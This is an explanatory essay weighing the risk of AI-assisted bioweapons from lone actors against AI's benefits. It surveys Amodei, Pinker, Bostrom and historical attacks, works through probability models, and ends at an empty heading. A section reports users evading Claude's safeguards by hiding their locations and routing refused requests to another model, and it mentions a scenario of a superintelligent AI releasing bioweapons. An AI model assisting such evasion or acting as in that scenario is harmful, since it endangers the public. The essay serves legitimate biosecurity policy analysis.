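# AI-Enabled Biological Weapons from Lone Actors, Weighed Against the Long-Run Benefits of AI

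## What the dispute is about

A biological weapon is a germ or toxin that someone releases to cause harm. Several governments built such weapons in the twentieth century. A few terrorist groups also tried, but most failed because growing and spreading a dangerous germ takes skills that few people have. Since about 2023, AI researchers, biologists and security specialists have argued over whether artificial intelligence is making this easier. Some fear that a publicly available AI system could guide one person through the work and enable them to start an epidemic. The same systems speed up drug discovery and may raise incomes across the world, so they also disagree about how to weigh a rare disaster against gains for billions of people.

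Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out the case for alarm in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that a mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that until now few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers lacks the training and discipline. A powerful AI could give the loner a virologist's skill. Amodei does not expect an attack as soon as this becomes possible, but "added up across millions of people and a few years of time" he thinks the risk is serious, and that an attack could kill millions.

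Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued for years that fears of this kind go far beyond the evidence. In a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he begins with the long rise in lifespan, health, wealth and education, and attributes much of the talk of doom to habits of mind and the respect given to pessimists. His list of newly fashionable threats includes teenagers who will "brew a genocidal virus" in their bedrooms. He sees genuine threats as problems to solve, but argues that false alarms also do harm. Some scientists doubt the danger on technical grounds. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* (Belshaw, 2026) reports the view of Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally, that physics and biology make it unlikely that an AI-designed virus could be both highly lethal and highly contagious.

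Amodei and Pinker disagree less than this suggests. Amodei calls a genius in every pocket "an amazing advance". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, grants that the dangers of AI are real but calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". They are also writing about different dangers. Pinker's 2018 essay predates the systems that worry Amodei, and his autumn 2026 dispute with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, covers much more than biological weapons. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) begins with four arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks people in general.

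### Which attackers, which attacks, which tools

A lone actor is one person, or a very small group, acting without the resources of a state or a large organisation. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters of 2001, fits this description. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was too large and had skilled members. States can hire all the biologists they need, so easier access to expertise changes less for them. They also have reasons for restraint. A background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) notes that governments still see limited military use in large-scale biological weapons, which are hard to control.

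A lone actor need not be a novice (someone with little or no laboratory experience). Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most of the biosecurity experts interviewed feared sophisticated actors more than novices. A resentful young virologist with AI help is more likely to succeed than a random person with a grudge. Amodei worries about both, but his argument about motive and ability mainly concerns people without training.

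How many people an attack can kill depends heavily on whether the germ passes from person to person. The anthrax letters, which Transformer describes as the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, killed five people. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the deaths were limited to those exposed to the spores. A contagious germ can spread well beyond the people first exposed. COVID-19 killed at least nine million people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In this dispute, a mass-casualty attack means a deliberate release that starts an epidemic, and forecasters mostly set the threshold at 100,000 deaths. No famous lone attacker has used a contagious germ. Amodei attributes this to lack of ability, though a sceptic could attribute some of it to lack of interest.

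Extinction is a separate claim that needs much stronger premises. An epidemic that killed ten million people would be one of the worst events of the century, but it would leave more than 99.8 per cent of humanity alive. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) separates AI safety from AI doom and disputes Alexander's estimates, which put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity between one in five and one in three. In the scenario Pinker quotes, a superintelligent AI decides to release biological weapons because people have got in its way, and no lone actor is involved. One can find that scenario absurd and still think a man-made epidemic likely enough to worry about. Amodei speaks mostly of deaths in the millions. He also raises a more remote danger, a hypothetical form of synthetic life that could in the worst case crowd out everything else on Earth, but he thinks that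 hastening it would take AI far more capable than any that existed in January 2026.

The word "AI" also covers two kinds of tool. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a general system that answers questions and gives instructions in ordinary language. A biological design tool is a specialised system that predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. When the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 experts in June 2025, several stressed that language models lower the barriers for a wide range of people, while others pointed to design tools, which may extend what skilled people can do.

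Outsiders find biological design tools hard to use. Transformer's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and got lost in the results. This may become less of an obstacle as language models increasingly operate other software. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the same writer that he expects people to put their biology questions to an AI agent, which will run the specialised tools and explain the output in plain words. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) reports that scientists have shown that AI can help produce novel viruses. Trained scientists did that work, so it is evidence of what experts can do with AI, but only weak evidence about novices. Many of these tools are free to copy, as are open-weight language models, whose files anyone can download, run and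 alter. The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

The risk that AI adds depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet and other existing resources alone. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Much of the argument is therefore about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing, such as a feel for why an experiment has failed. If laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a novice with perfect instructions will still fail. Amodei answers that a model does more than provide instructions. He compares it to an expert on a technical support line who, over weeks or months, helps an ordinary person fix each problem as it comes up.

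### How the worry grew

The idea is much older than today's AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that individuals and small groups could misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with knowledge alone, because these technologies would need no large facilities. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. Joy called the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that engineered organisms and machines, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. He also expected genetic engineering to treat most diseases and perhaps cure them.

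In hindsight, the weak step in Joy's argument is the claim that "knowledge alone" is enough. Genomes are now freely available, and according to Transformer the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Amodei quotes Joy at length and in effect repairs the argument by saying that published facts never sufficed because they left out practical know-how, which AI may now supply. But attacks may instead be rare because people who have the skill seldom want to carry them out.

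In his 2003 book *Our Final Hour*, the British astronomer Martin Rees warned that humanity might destroy itself and described about a dozen ways it could happen. Pinker cites the book as an example of the genre and singles out its most exotic physics, such as a particle collider that creates a black hole. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general version of the worry, the "vulnerable world" hypothesis that some level of technology would almost certainly bring devastation unless societies policed themselves far more closely.

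From 2023, the companies that build the systems also issued warnings. Sceptics replied at first that a search engine already offered everything a language model did. Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, so the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Transformer reports that in December 2025, OpenAI said its GPT-5.2 model was "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins.

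The companies' views should be taken seriously because they see test results and user records that outsiders do not, and because the safeguards cost them money. Their evidence is still hard to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", as Transformer notes. Five suspicious users are a sign that some people ask, but this does not show what they meant to do or whether an answer would have helped them.

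### Two questions in one

"Does the risk outweigh the benefits?" can mean two things. One is whether the world is better off with AI at all, which requires weighing every harm, including epidemics, against every gain in health and income. The other is whether a particular release or safeguard is worthwhile. This requires a marginal comparison, such as between the risk a safeguard removes and the benefits it prevents.

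Whether AI does more good than harm and whether a particular safeguard does are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI saves a million lives a year and that lone actors using AI kill 10,000 people a year on average. AI then saves a hundred times as many people as those actors kill. A safeguard that halved the 10,000 deaths but slowed medical research enough that AI saved 1,000 fewer lives would be worth having, because it would prevent 5,000 deaths. The total of a million lives saved doesn't affect that comparison. If the safeguard prevented only 500 of the 10,000 deaths, it would do more harm than good, even though the danger from AI would be the same in both cases.

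Amodei argues mostly for particular safeguards and does not propose giving up AI. One safeguard he defends is filters that block dangerous answers, which in some models account for close to 5 per cent of running costs. Pinker's record of human progress bears mainly on whether the world gains from technology as a whole. But he also has a point about particular precautions, because money and attention spent on an imaginary danger cannot go to a real one.

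The benefits and risks of AI are hardest to separate in medicine. According to *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that information for making a vaccine can also help to make a weapon. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggested to *Transformer* that developers leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of the training data. The models would then be less useful for some research but very hard to misuse. He suspects that this tradeoff is worth it, though someone who works on vaccines might weigh it differently.

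### What an answer would need

Many of the unanswered questions are factual. How many people want to start an epidemic, and how many of them would keep trying for months? How much does AI raise a novice's chance of success, or a trained biologist's? How likely is an attack in a given year, and how many people would it kill? The questions about benefits are equally difficult. How much of the promised gain would arrive without AI, and how much depends on the same abilities that make the systems dangerous? Judging any safeguard also requires knowing what it achieves when people can easily download open-weight models.

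The evidence on these points is thin, partly because there have been so few attacks. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it very hard to tell whether lack of knowledge has stopped people. Studies of AI also go out of date. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. Pinker argues that when evidence is this limited, a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for a highly improbable event essentially expresses the confidence of the person giving it.

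People who agreed on every figure could still disagree on moral questions. The simplest rule is to compare expected deaths, calculated by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the deaths it would cause and adding up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an epidemic that kills ten million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, the same as 10,000 certain, separate deaths a year. Some people prefer the separate deaths, which is called catastrophe aversion, and it is not obvious whether they are making a mistake. When the distribution of deaths has a heavy tail, rare, very large events account for much of the average, so the result depends on the probabilities that are hardest to estimate.

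To compare deaths with income, economists usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people will give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to escape a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. This value comes from small everyday risks, and it is debatable whether it holds for an event that could kill millions at once. The fairness of the trade is also debatable, because the people who would die in an epidemic might not be the ones who gained from AI, and nobody has asked for their consent.

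## The argument that wide access makes an attack likely

The case for alarm has four premises:

1. Few people now have both the skill and the wish to cause an epidemic.
2. AI spreads the skill.
3. In a large population, some people have the wish.
4. One success is enough for a catastrophe.

Put together, they suggest that wide access to AI makes an attack likely in time.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2017) argues in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* that as it gets easier for one member of a group to destroy the whole group, and as the group grows, the chance that somebody does it approaches certainty. The group is now everyone on the planet, so he worries about the least-controlled person in the least-controlled country. Schneier accepts Pinker's evidence that violence has declined over the long run, but those trends describe the average person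 with average technology. The most extreme person with the most extreme technology can become more dangerous even while the average improves.

People have given similar warnings before. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) examines why bioethicists predict catastrophic bioterrorism when new biotechnologies emerge, and no such catastrophe has followed so far. This record is a reason to check each step of the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that AI is another false alarm. Earlier advances mainly helped people who already had laboratory skills, while a language model can also coach a beginner.

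The premises also don't show that an attack is likely. Even if many people have the skill to carry one out and some people want to, there may be no one who has both the skill and the desire, or the few who have both may never try. The argument needs a reason to think that AI gives the skill to people who want to attack, and some estimate of how often they would succeed.

### Ability and motive

Amodei contrasts the virologist with the disturbed loner and suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because long training in effect screens out people who would want to carry out an attack. There are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei fears that AI will break the correlation, because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If he is right,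 people who gain the ability through AI pose a greater risk than those who already had it, because they never went through that training.

This is plausible, but Amodei gives no figures for it, and another explanation fits the rarity of attacks by skilled biologists equally well. Perhaps hardly anybody, trained or not, wants to start an epidemic, in which case most people who gain the ability won't use it either. Manheim makes a similar point to Transformer, saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism" and that they're busy.

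### The arithmetic of many people

Suppose that N people are capable of causing an epidemic, and that each has a chance p of doing so in a given year. The figure p covers everything that has to happen: the person must want to do it, try, avoid getting caught and succeed. Each person therefore has a chance 1 − p of not causing an epidemic. If the N people act independently, the chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^N, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one succeeds is

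1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in 100 million and N is 100,000, the yearly chance is about 0.1 per cent. With a million capable people, it is about 1 per cent. While the chance is small, it is almost equal to N times p, so ten times as many people means about ten times the risk. Small yearly chances also add up over time, as the table shows for the same p.

| Capable people (N) | Chance in 1 year | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 50 years |
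|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 10,000,000 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a two-parameter model to estimate how long civilisations last once thousands or millions of individuals can end them. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance every year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, the median lifespan of civilisation would be 3.8 years. If knowledge is useless without money for staff and equipment, and only 2,755 well-funded entities have that same chance, the median rises to 251 years. But if one of those entities has a 15 per cent chance, the median drops to 4.2 years. Counting capable people can therefore badly underestimate the risk when one determined group is far more dangerous than the rest.

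The results depend just as heavily on p, which nobody has measured. If p were one in 100 million for each of those 180,000 people, the median would be about 385 years.

The historical record puts a loose upper limit on p, the yearly chance that a person able to cause a mass-casualty epidemic does so. Suppose 180,000 people had been able to cause one for the past 20 years, and p was one in a million. The expected number of attacks would be 3.6, and the chance of seeing none would be below 3 per cent. There is no known case, which counts against a p that high for a group that large. If p were one in 100 million or one in a billion, there would probably have been no attacks.

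Pinker's complaint that very small probabilities mostly express somebody's confidence applies fully here. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* replies that knowing very bad things can happen is enough to justify modest spending on preventing them. That seems right, but it helps much less in deciding whether to restrict a useful technology, because that decision depends heavily on the size of the risk.

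### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom takes the argument to its extreme with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to build one.

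Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but he would have had to explain the danger to the colleagues he wanted to silence, and others would have made the discovery anyway. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the physicists who lost their jobs would have tried to guess the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Even in his optimistic version, Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. He concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear bombs are hard to make.

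Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Under his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development eventually makes devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no authority can make states cooperate on global problems, and people's motives vary widely.

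Bostrom argues that a technology can be ruinous even if it is only moderately easy to use, and so harder than the glass and battery, provided the harm is extreme. In his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year of work, but a single release of their germ kills billions. He thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years. He counts an outcome as devastation only if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies or world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people, roughly 12,000 times the figure of 100,000 deaths that forecasters of lone attacks mostly use. Someone can therefore accept that AI makes an attack of the smaller kind likely and still doubt that the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

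Threats of punishment will not deter the residual, so Bostrom turns to policing that stops attacks before they happen. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems monitor the feeds, and officers step in when they see something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. The system would have to cover every country, since one careless state could let a plague loose on all the others, so he also argues for much stronger global governance. Governments might need to build the system in advance and leave it on standby, because a dangerous discovery might allow only days or hours of warning.

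Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, acknowledges that such a surveillance system could entrench a despot, and does not say whether it would be worth having. The case for it also weakens quickly as the expected death toll falls. A 1 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, which would justify many precautions but hardly a requirement that everyone wear a camera.

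The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not yet seen a data series showing that individuals and small groups can do increasing damage. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend in 2018 and found no strong one. Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad law, and says that people who look for new advantages of stronger government should look equally hard for new drawbacks. The lack of a strong trend is good evidence against a steady increase in danger, but weaker evidence against a sudden one. A contagious germ could cause a sudden increase because the number of deaths would no longer depend on how many weapons the attacker could carry.

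The astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests the gentler remedy of mapping in advance where the dangerous technologies lie and using deradicalisation to reduce the number of people in the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom estimates that halving that number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He does not know whether devastation would take one such person, a hundred or ten thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so halving the group helps only if the number required falls between the old size and the new one. But that reasoning fits a world where many people are ready to attack. If the chance of any attack is around 1 per cent a year, halving the number of would-be attackers roughly halves the risk, and deradicalisation looks much more useful.

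### Where the inference could fail

Laboratory trials can partly test whether AI spreads the skill. Even if it does, the risk need not rise in proportion to the number of capable people. Suppose 10,000 experts each have a one-in-10-million chance of causing an epidemic in a given year, for a total risk of 0.1 per cent. AI then makes a million novices capable, but they are clumsier or less interested, so each has only a one-in-a-billion chance. Together they add another 0.1 per cent, which doubles the risk even though the number of capable people has grown about a hundredfold.

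Amodei would reply that the novices may want to attack more strongly than the experts do, and that their clumsiness matters less as models improve and can correct more of their mistakes. AI also helps the experts. If it doubled their chance of success, that alone would add as much risk as the million novices did.

Attempts may also succeed or fail together. For example, there might be a 90 per cent chance that AI can't make novices capable, because hands-on skill matters too much, and a 10 per cent chance that it can, in which case each user has a one-in-10-million chance a year of causing an epidemic. The average chance per user would still be one in 100 million, but the chance of an attack within 50 years from 10 million users would be about 10 per cent, instead of the 99 per cent in the table. Adding more users could not raise it further, because there would be a 90 per cent chance that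 they all fail for the same reason. Schneier's near-certainty therefore depends on being sure that AI can make novices capable.

Ten per cent is still a lot, and one attempt can inspire others. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easy-to-make weapon, the idea would occur to people everywhere. Imitation could lead to a second attack soon after the first, though it wouldn't make the first more likely.

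Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who gain the ability to make a biological weapon may not use it. A germ may well infect the person who releases it. It is also hard to aim at chosen victims and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. The work might take months, and most disturbed individuals don't have the patience for that, or much reason to attempt it if they can get a gun the same day.

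Amodei nevertheless calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and terrorists with a cause can be patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. Simpler weapons would not satisfy someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Some people might even see no point in a small attack but want a very large one, for example because they believe the planet would be better off without humans. The availability of guns probably makes p much smaller, but that is no reason to think p is zero.

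Finally, defences may improve as access spreads, since the same models can help people who develop vaccines or watch for outbreaks. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends heavily on the world it enters, including how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it, and not on physics alone. He proposes a rough opposite to Bostrom's view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, and he sees a continuum of positions between the two. If better defences steadily halved the yearly chance of an attack every five years, a risk that began at 1 per cent a year would add up to less than 8 per cent over all future time, so an attack would never become likely.

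Amodei expects less from defence, because germs spread rapidly without further help from the attacker, while somebody has to organise testing, vaccination and treatment for millions of people. Humanity's survival of natural plagues is not completely reassuring either. Nielsen notes that possibilities arise at random in nature, whereas a person who understands the subject can search for the harmful ones. Defences also have to arrive in time. If they took ten years to catch up and the chance of an attack were 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one attack in that time would be nearly 10 per cent.

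## How many people would try, and what past attacks show

An estimate of how many people could cause an epidemic is only useful with some idea of how many of them would try. A survey can't measure this, so the evidence is what people have done so far. That evidence is limited, since Steph Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks. The table lists four well-known ones, plus a nerve-gas attack and a failed plot that often come up in the same debate.

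| Year | Who | What they did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1763 | A British commander in North America | Plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox | Unknown |
| 1970s | The government of Rhodesia | Used chemical and biological weapons on African nationalists | Hundreds |
| 1984 | The Rajneeshee cult in Oregon | Contaminated food in ten restaurants | 0 |
| 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo | Released nerve gas on the subway | 14 |
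| 2001 | Probably Bruce Ivins, in the United States | Posted anthrax spores | 5 |
| 2018 | A jihadist in Cologne | Made a toxin for a small bomb, but police intervened | 0 |

The Rhodesian and Cologne cases come from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI. The Rhodesian government killed far more people than all the terrorists in the table combined. The Rajneeshees, one of the historical cases in *How to solve AI biosecurity*, were trying to incapacitate people, and about 750 fell ill. None of the terrorists used a germ that spreads easily from person to person, and there is no known case of a lone actor or a terrorist group starting an epidemic.

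Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people want to kill on a very large scale, and that having a lot of money and staff doesn't ensure they can. Righetti reports that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of at least half a billion dollars. By comparison, al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the September 11 attacks. Aum's work on biological weapons caused no known deaths.

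The Tokyo attack failed, by the cult's own standards, at a late stage. Its members had made the gas, but David Manheim told Transformer that they never worked out where and how to release it. Their original plan could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. The failure of a rich organisation is some evidence that a loner would fail too. It is weaker evidence if the loner has AI, because the cult's mistake was in planning, which language models already do well in some fields. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, said that most evaluations look at designing and producing a germ, and that the operational side of an attack is less well understood.

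By contrast, the anthrax mailer was one trained person with professional access who acted alone, if investigators were right about Ivins. That would make Ivins, like Kaczynski, an exception to Amodei's idea that long training screens out would-be attackers. Still, the letters are poor evidence that skilled people want to cause epidemics. The sender chose a germ that rarely passes between people, and nothing about the attack suggests the aim was to kill millions.

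### What a clean record can rule out

Pinker takes the absence of any such epidemic as a reason for confidence. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article the two men wrote together, Rees recounts Pinker's argument that when an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, "the odds are stacked against it". We can calculate how unlikely such an event is.

Suppose that the chance of a lone actor causing an epidemic is p in every year. The chance of n years in a row without one is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that fits the record reasonably well, set this expression equal to 5 per cent, the usual cut-off in statistics, and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the answer is close to

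3/n

If the yearly risk had been higher than that, the chance of at least one epidemic by now would have been above 95 per cent.

Fifty years is a natural period to use because genetic engineering is roughly that old. In 1975, leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree which of the new experiments nobody should do. Fifty years without such an attack give an upper bound of 3/50, or 6 per cent, on the annual risk. As the table shows, this is far from ruling out an annual risk of 1 per cent.

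| True yearly risk | Chance of 50 clean years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 3% | 22% |
| 6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 per cent in this way would take 300 years without such an attack, and ruling out 0.1 per cent would take 3,000.

The 6 per cent is an upper limit, not an estimate. Someone who already had other reasons to think the risk was tiny should be slightly more confident of that after 50 years without such an attack. If a person starts out thinking that 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent are equally likely, those 50 years should move them to odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. Pinker is right that the record points to a lower risk, but it is weak evidence.

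A bigger problem with using this record to judge AI is that the calculation treats the risk as constant, when the dispute is about whether AI is raising it. Warnings from the AI companies began in 2023. Four years without such an attack exclude only a yearly risk above about 53 per cent (the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate when n is this small), which is too high a limit to be useful.

### The biologists who don't attack

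The sceptics' best evidence may be the behaviour of people who already have the training, such as the nearly 10,000 who earn doctorates in biology and biomedicine in the United States each year. Transformer points out that many more people have this expertise than 25 years ago, yet no biological attack in the country since then has been deadlier than the 2001 anthrax letters.

The 3/n rule can also give a rough upper bound using person-years instead of calendar years. Twenty-five yearly classes of 10,000 American graduates, who have held their doctorates for about 12.5 years on average, add up to roughly three million person-years. None of these people is known to have started an epidemic, so the upper bound is about one in a million per person per year. The bound would be higher if it counted only people capable of causing an epidemic, because many biologists with doctorates have never worked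 with viruses and could not cause one if they wanted to.

If one in a million capable people caused an epidemic each year, a population of ten million capable people would cause ten epidemics a year, while a rate of one in a billion would mean one epidemic a century. The biologists' good behaviour is compatible with both rates. The main reply to the sceptics is therefore that a motive can be too rare to show up among a few hundred thousand experts and still matter a great deal among millions of people.

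Righetti estimates how many people able to engineer a virus would try in a given year, relying mostly on judgement because there is so little data. The guesses are about 0.3 in a million for biologists with laboratory doctorates, 0.03 in a million for science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 in a million for others. Even if all of the roughly 150,000 biologists with such doctorates in Righetti's model were able to engineer a virus, they would make one attempt about every 22 years.

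Righetti guesses that trained biologists are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, which does not fit well with Amodei's negative correlation between ability and motive. Perhaps people who want to do harm use the methods they already know. If so, the millions of people whom AI might make capable would be less dangerous, on average, than the experts are now.

However, the number of people who try may depend on how hard the task is. Righetti notes that technical difficulty is the most common explanation for the lack of epidemic terrorism, and that this difficulty is part of why so few people attempt it. Someone who would like to start an epidemic but assumes it is impossible won't try, and so will never appear in the record of attempts. Righetti's model therefore doubles the rate of attempts among people without biology doctorates once AI can coach them. Doubling is a guess,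 and the true factor could as easily be one or five.

### What users have asked Claude for

AI companies can see some of what people try to do with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases, and Anthropic believes no private company had released such evidence before.

In one case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research at a military research institute. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers had arranged for a competitor's model to answer whatever Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

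In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that the help was mostly clerical. A customer of a different reseller had a more capable model draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The last two cases were projects with largely medical aims that involved toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One of those researchers told Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports.

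The people in all five cases hid which country they were in. This does not by itself show bad intent, because anyone in an unsupported country has to do it to use Claude, even for help with a vaccine. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science. The people in the five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm.

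Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes further than the evidence. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's own conclusion is narrower. It sees no evidence of an imminent attack with Claude's help, but finds that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls to do work that could serve either medicine or weapons.

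None of the five cases involved a lone attacker. This is only weak evidence that such people are rare, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and did not publish a count of everything it found. A novice who asked a crude question, was refused and gave up would probably not have been included, and neither would anyone who used an open-weight model on their own computer.

The same publication's section on hacking does include lone individuals. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker and several criminals running campaigns against many victims that would have required teams of skilled people a year earlier. AI can evidently replace an organisation when all the work happens on a computer. Causing an epidemic also requires laboratory work, so the comparison applies only in part.

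### Whether lone actors are the wrong worry

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank, say AI companies focus too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist". They argue that this leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". It also leaves out chemical weapons, explosives and germs that don't spread between people. Making these takes different steps, so testing whether a model can help with a pandemic virus reveals little about whether it can help with them. Hersman and Nelson want separate tests for each. Mauroni quotes them at length in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

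Like them, Mauroni is impatient with the idea of a lone virus-maker, but he is much more sceptical of the danger as a whole. He doubts that an angry loner could handle the material safely, produce something that works, release it effectively and tell nobody beforehand. He also asks which existing terrorist groups have such ambitions ("Name one"), and why a state would need AI to develop a new weapon when older ones would do. He cites a 2005 assessment by Milton Leitenberg, who found that studies of bioterrorism relied on spurious statistics and greatly exaggerated the feasibility and consequences of an attack. Mauroni thinks governments should compare their spending on this remote possibility with their spending on natural pandemics, which are far more probable and could affect tens of millions of people.

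It is fair to ask which group would attempt such an attack, and the question is hard to answer. But Aum Shinrikyo was such a group, and few people outside Japan had heard of it before 1995. The comparison with natural pandemics is a stronger argument about budgets than about AI, because money for vaccines and outbreak detection helps against both natural pandemics and deliberate attacks.

Righetti gives two reasons for studying lone actors anyway. A contagious germ could kill more than 100,000 people, which most other weapons could not, and lone actors are among the least able attackers today, so AI has the most room to change what they can do. Righetti counts groups of up to five people as lone wolves, which excludes Aum, but agrees that states and larger groups need their own analysis and treats estimates for lone actors as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

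Hersman and Nelson's point about neglect still holds, and Anthropic's cases support it because they involve institutions rather than loners. But this doesn't show that the risk from loners is small. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology poll of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main danger in lower barriers for both less-skilled actors and states.

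### The bet between Rees and Pinker

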